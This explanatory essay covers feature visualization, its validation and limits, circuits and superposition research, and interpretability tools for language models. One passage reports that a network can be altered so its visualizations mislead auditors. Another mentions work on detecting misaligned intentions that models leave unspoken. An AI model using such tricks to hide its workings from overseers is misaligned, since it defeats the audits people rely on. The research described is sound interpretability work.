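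Fel and colleagues also caution against overvaluing realism, since an informative picture may have to look unnatural if the network relies on something odd. When they removed the random crops, the added noise and the transparency mask from MACO, the class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures became less like photographs of the class.

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, replaces activation maximization entirely. It changes a new image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from a set of photographs. For a class, the set is 50 photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, it is the 50 photograph crops that activate the unit most.

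Suppose a muzzle channel has only four positions, and in photographs of a single dog its activations, sorted by size, are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The unfinished picture has a muzzle everywhere, with activations 9, 7, 8 and 6. VITAL matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, which gives the four positions the targets 6, 0, 1 and 0. The quantity to reduce is the average squared difference:

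(3² + 7² + 7² + 6²) / 4 = 35.75

VITAL reduces the difference between a picture's sorted activations and those of reference photographs. In a picture with four muzzles, this removes most of the surplus ones, whereas maximizing the activation would have rewarded all four. Because the activations are sorted before they are compared, the remaining muzzle can be anywhere in the picture. For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit's response. Grass behind a bird's beak may activate many channels in the reference photographs, but it contributes little to a beak unit and so has little influence on the picture.

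Görgün and colleagues tested the result in 2025 on 58 people, with three tasks:

- Participants read a class name and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each method's picture showed it.
- They looked at the photograph crops that most activate a unit inside the network and rated how well the pictures from VITAL and MACO matched them.
- They described a picture in their own words without knowing the class, and a language program measured how close the description was to the class name.

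VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher. At the 5th percentile, its similarity was nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The third task is good evidence that people can recognize what VITAL's pictures show. The second is much weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its picture from the same kind of crops that participants compare it with. Participants did not have to predict what the network would do in any of the three tasks.

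In a smaller study modelled on the patch test, 42 people did have to make predictions. For units inside the network, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 recipe. For classes, the figures were 100, 93 and 90 per cent. The class percentages are consistent with each person giving one answer per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers out of 42. People scored 67 per cent with the 2017 recipe in the 2021 study, so these questions were probably much easier, and the two studies' figures can't be compared directly. Here too, Görgün and colleagues give no score for people who saw dataset examples.

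### Whether the network processes the picture like a photograph

Researchers can also check a picture by looking inside the network instead of testing people. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Don't trust your eyes* that if a picture explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat.

They checked this on an ordinary GoogLeNet, using pictures made with the 2017 method for the class scores. They chose classes because the right answer is known for them, whereas nobody knows for certain what a unit in the middle of the network responds to. At every layer, they ranked the activations for two images by size and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They did this for two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and an optimized picture of the same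 class. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the agreement between photographs of the same class and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized pictures scored close to 0. A picture made for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The agreement rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that processing may differ in the low layers, since a picture can show the right object in the wrong colours, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, where the 2017 article had found object parts.

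That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The comparison uses all of a layer's activations, including those that respond to backgrounds such as lawns and sofas. Photographs of cats often share these backgrounds, but an optimized picture may rightly leave them out, so it could show the right feature and still score low. The experiment also covers only pictures optimized for class scores, and a picture of a texture channel in an early layer might do better. Still, a score near 0 across so many layers is hard to explain by missing backgrounds alone. It means at least that the picture reaches its high class score largely through different activations from those a photograph produces.

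VITAL should do better on this test because it copies the activations of photographs in several layers. For the same reason, a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that never uses those activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures mislead while it classifies photographs almost as before. They therefore advise against relying on such pictures to audit a network that someone else trained.

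### What the highest activation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether the method could come with a guarantee if it worked perfectly. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image, and suppose that optimization finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well someone could use this information to predict f for a new image.

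In a simple example, an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, and two units both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Unit A rises very slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.9 and then steeply to 1, while unit B rises steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.1 and then very slowly to 1. Optimization gives identical results for both, but at x = 0.5, unit A outputs about 0.006 and unit B about 0.994. Someone who has only the optimized images can do no better than guess 0.5, and will be wrong by almost 0.5 for either unit.

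The theorem says that this is the general situation. Anyone can guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, and the error is then never more than

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

For neural networks, including trained ones, no method of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, another unit exists with the same two extreme images for which the guess has at least this large an error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

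Even very simple functions can reach their maximum and minimum on the same images but respond differently to others. Suppose one unit computes 0.99 × (first pixel) + 0.01 × (second pixel) and another uses the same weights swapped. Both are highest when both pixels are 1 and lowest when both are 0, but if only the first pixel is 1, the first unit outputs 0.99 and the second 0.01. The guarantee holds for a function that is constant, or a straight line in a single input. If the activation is known to change only slowly from one image to the next, one can at least tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

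This is a statement about the worst case. It means that a picture can't be trusted merely because the optimization went well, but it doesn't show that the pictures of GoogLeNet's channels are wrong. People who saw those pictures did predict better than chance. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", a sentence that Geirhos and colleagues quote.

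The theorem also suggests why photographs are useful alongside optimized images. Each photograph with a measured activation shows the function's value at one more point, and photographs with middling activations show it where the optimized images leave it undetermined. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a unit, and other methods to confirm them.

### A checklist for readers

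1. Find out what the picture was optimized for, and whether the method used real photographs or an image generator. If it did, some of the realism comes from there.
2. Ask for several pictures of the same unit, and for pictures with very low activation too. Borowski and colleagues found that both tend to improve people's predictions.
3. Compare the picture's activation with that of the strongest photograph. In their first experiment, optimized pictures usually reached about ten times the activation of the photographs.
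4. Look at dataset examples, and also at photographs with moderate activation.
5. Write down what the picture suggests, such as "this channel responds to muzzles", and test it on new photographs. Cover the muzzle, then cover something else of the same size, and measure the activation each time.

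## How the pictures were used in later research, and what Mordvintsev says of them

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), Mordvintsev and six colleagues combined pictures of features with attribution, an estimate of how much each part of a network contributed to its answer. They used attribution because knowing that one of GoogLeNet's channels responds to floppy ears isn't enough to tell whether the ears are why the network labelled a particular photograph "Labrador retriever".

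### From a picture to an answer

Their basic tool, which they called a semantic dictionary, lists the most active channels at each position in a photograph and shows each channel's optimized picture in place of its index number. For a position over the Labrador's head, it might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, for example, which seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ear and in what surrounds it.

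To estimate a channel's contribution, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it:

contribution ≈ activation × ∂(class score)/∂(activation)

Suppose the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 3, and each extra unit would raise the Labrador score by 0.4. Its contribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A fur channel with an activation of 6 and a rate of 0.05 contributes only 0.3, although it is twice as active. The rates come from a backward pass like DeepDream's, but it stops at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

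The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, which can lead to large errors. If a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, the score is 6, but the formula credits each activation with all 6. Raising the activations from zero one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the one raised second gets all the credit. The researchers argued that this hardly matters between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, their only evidence was their experience that attribution from high-level features to the answer was more consistent than attribution from pixels.

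Even a single layer also contained too much to look at. The researchers compressed a layer's table of activations with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones without negative entries. For inception 4c, with six groups, the smaller tables would have 196 × 6 entries (positions by groups) and 6 × 512 (groups by channels), or 4,248 in all instead of 100,352. Each group has a map of where it is active and a mixture of channels that can have its own optimized picture. But each photograph needs its own set of groups.

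All of this depends on a channel meaning roughly the same thing in every photograph, and on the optimized picture showing that meaning. The researchers acknowledged both assumptions and called their interfaces speculative. They also warned against training a network until it looks right in such an interface, since that training might make the interface misleading.

According to the article's list of contributions, the work grew out of interface demonstrations that Mordvintsev made in 2015, which combined feature visualizations with activations. Olah generalized them in 2017 and added attribution. The article's pictures came from the Lucid library, and its notebooks let readers repeat the analyses. Google's announcement, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), presents the work as a continuation of the research behind DeepDream.

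### Reading the weights of a curve detector

Attribution describes how the network processed one photograph, whereas the weights are the same for every photograph. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, used the pictures to label features and read the weights connecting them. They called a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Mordvintsev was not an author, but they wrote that all their work on GoogLeNet was indebted to his early explorations.

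Their most thoroughly tested example is a family of curve detectors in the layer mixed3b, fairly early in the network. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each curve detector in mixed3b. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve.

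With invented numbers, a full arch detector might weight the simple arch detector's output by 0.5 at each of five positions along an arch. If a photograph contains an arch there, the simple arch detector outputs 2 at each position, which adds 5 × 0.5 × 2 = 5. If it contains a bowl shape instead, the simple arch detector outputs nothing and the simple bowl detector is active. The weights on the bowl detector's output are negative. At −0.4 each, they add 5 × (−0.4) × 2 = −4, and the full detector outputs zero. So the full detector is active when small pieces of curve line up along a larger curve of the same kind.

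Optimized pictures of these neurons show curves, but Olah and colleagues offered six other kinds of evidence:

- The photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain imperfect or slightly rotated ones.
- Computer-drawn curves activate it only near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
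- When one of its photographs is rotated, its activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.
- The weights leading into it implement curve detection, as in the example above.
- The neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
- The researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

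This is much better evidence than a picture alone. The rotated photographs and drawn curves measure the neuron's response between its extremes, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that extreme images guarantee nothing about that range. The handmade circuit tests whether the explanation is complete enough to build from. But Olah and colleagues didn't know what many of the smaller weights do, and couldn't rule out that the neuron responds to something else in rare cases. The grids they read also combine two successive operations into one, ignoring a step between them that replaces negative values with zero. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is a later article devoted to the circuit.

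Weights can also reveal what a picture doesn't show. One higher-level neuron responds to dogs' heads facing either way. The weights show separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. The neuron's optimized picture has an impossible geometry, which on its own could wrongly suggest that the network accepts any jumble of eyes, snout and fur.

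Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They suspected that networks generally learn the same features, but called their evidence anecdotal.

### The car detector and superposition

A neuron in the layer mixed4c responds to cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer had no similarly pure car detector. The car neuron fed instead into several neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs.

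They called this superposition. The hypothesis is that a network spreads a feature over neurons that mostly represent other features, which lets it store more features than it has neurons. This would explain polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

A small example shows how this could work. Two numbers can store three features if each feature gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

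dog = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. A car alone is stored as (−0.5, 0.87), which gives 1 for car and 0 for dog and boat. A dog and a car together are stored as (0.5, 0.87), which gives only 0.5 for each. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely appear together, but its drawback is that all three affect the first number. Hundreds of neurons have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

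If networks do this, the individual neurons are the wrong things to picture, and researchers need the directions. In 2017 Mordvintsev and his coauthors had no good way to choose them. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from data. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations a as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths h₁, h₂ and so on that can't be negative. A common version minimizes

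‖a − (h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ · (h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes every nonzero strength, so the autoencoder uses few directions for any one image. If it has learned the three directions above, it can represent the car photograph as 1 × car.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers. The autoencoders recovered additional curve detectors that filled gaps among those already known, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with fewer meanings. *Zoom In* had described the curve neurons as covering every orientation, but the set was apparently less complete than that. This is a useful check on the method because researchers already knew what a missing curve detector should look like. It doesn't show that sparse autoencoders work equally well in late layers, where nobody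 knows so clearly what to expect.

### A coauthor changes his mind

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, rejected the superposition explanation for GoogLeNet. Cammarata coauthored *Zoom In* and found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. It was the only circuit of its kind that they published and the only one he ever saw. The hypothesis requires a later neuron to read the supposedly hidden combination of dog neurons, and he now writes that none does.

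He blames GoogLeNet's architecture and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he counts 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the new version as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

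Cammarata also now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2020 he and his coauthors had used the optimized pictures to rule out this kind of shared feature, so the pictures evidently didn't settle the question. Drawn V shapes with no cat or car would be a better test, as would photographs of cats with the V covered.

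The retraining result is striking, but a clean new network doesn't prove that the old one had no superposition. Cammarata's other evidence is more direct. He retrained the original architecture, followed its least legible neurons through training, and saw them spread into neighbouring subjects rather than arbitrary ones. But Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that none of the newer networks they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, though they measured how well people predicted a unit's response, not whether people judged a neuron easy to interpret. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

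### Why language models need other tools

Feature visualization works because pixels can change gradually, so an optimizer can follow the gradient. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which an optimizer can change smoothly. But the optimizer usually ends up at a point that corresponds to no token, and the nearest real token may not activate the neuron at all. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

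Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list what researchers use instead:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions |
| Transcoder | Imitates a layer's computation, using a few learned features at a time |
| Probe | Predicts a chosen property, such as the language of a text, from the activations |
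| Steering vector | Changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations |
| Lens | Translates activations in the middle of the model into tokens |
| Text description | Describes activations in ordinary language, written by a separate model |

Some of these tools have a documented connection to the image work. Shone and Dunlap cite *Zoom In* among the studies that found polysemantic neurons, which led researchers to shift their focus from single neurons to learned features. So the pictures helped researchers find the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

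Some later work only resembles DeepDream. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, also uses derivatives of a trained network with its weights fixed. DeepDream uses them to change the input, while the lens averages them over many positions in text to find which concepts the model represents partway through its computation. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and gives little weight to clusters with noisy derivatives. Derivatives are such a basic tool in this field that the similarity isn't evidence of influence.

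Some researchers are now returning to single neurons, including those in language models. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password cracker John the Ripper. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

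Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons' poles (their positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable by the most generous measure. He warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what qualifies as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports him with the finding that language-model neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. But he co-wrote that paper, so the work by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic is more independent support.

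Two large teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It made this change partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

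### What Mordvintsev says

Miller reports that Mordvintsev saw the hidden layers as "transparent but very, very obscure", never as black boxes. The description suits GoogLeNet, because anyone can download the network and print every weight and activation, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

In the interview that Bailey published in January 2019, Mordvintsev recalled that he had stayed out of the public discussion of DeepDream because he wanted to understand more deeply how things worked. By then he had coauthored *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but he said that after three years of research he still couldn't claim to understand it. He had recently gone back to the same network and found "a beautiful universe of patterns" by being more selective.

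Mordvintsev's later research is mostly about self-organization and artificial life, particularly neural cellular automata. These are grids of cells in which every cell uses the same small neural network to repeatedly update its state from those of its neighbours. Training adjusts the network until the cells together grow a chosen pattern, and can also enable them to repair it after damage.

Mordvintsev explained the change in *Can computation become conscious?*, an August 2026 interview with the gallerist Kate Vass. It was part of a series accompanying Kate Vass Galerie's *Emergence* (2026), an exhibition about complex systems. He grew up with books on cellular automata, so artificial life felt like a return to an early interest. DeepDream was part of his efforts to understand deep networks and differentiable programming (writing programs whose parts can be adjusted by following gradients),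 and it gave him useful tools for his later work. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton with fixed rules, changing one cell can destroy a large structure. He wanted his own automata, whose rules are learned, to withstand such damage.

Vass also asked what would make a system conscious. Mordvintsev called his thinking "largely second-hand" and named the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the biologist Michael Levin and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas as influences. He emphasizes a system's ability to model and predict the world, which at some point requires it to model itself. But he also thinks that, in practice, AIs will "become" conscious once people start to recognize them as conscious, and that he has a real chance of living to see it. Researchers could look for a self-model inside a network, but recognition depends on the people outside it, and he doesn't say what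 would follow if the two criteria gave different results.

In the 2025 conversation with Karl Sims that Peter Bauman moderated for Le Random, Mordvintsev called artificial general intelligence a myth, arguing that humans don't have general intelligence either. He doesn't take a position on AI risk or governance in any of these interviews.
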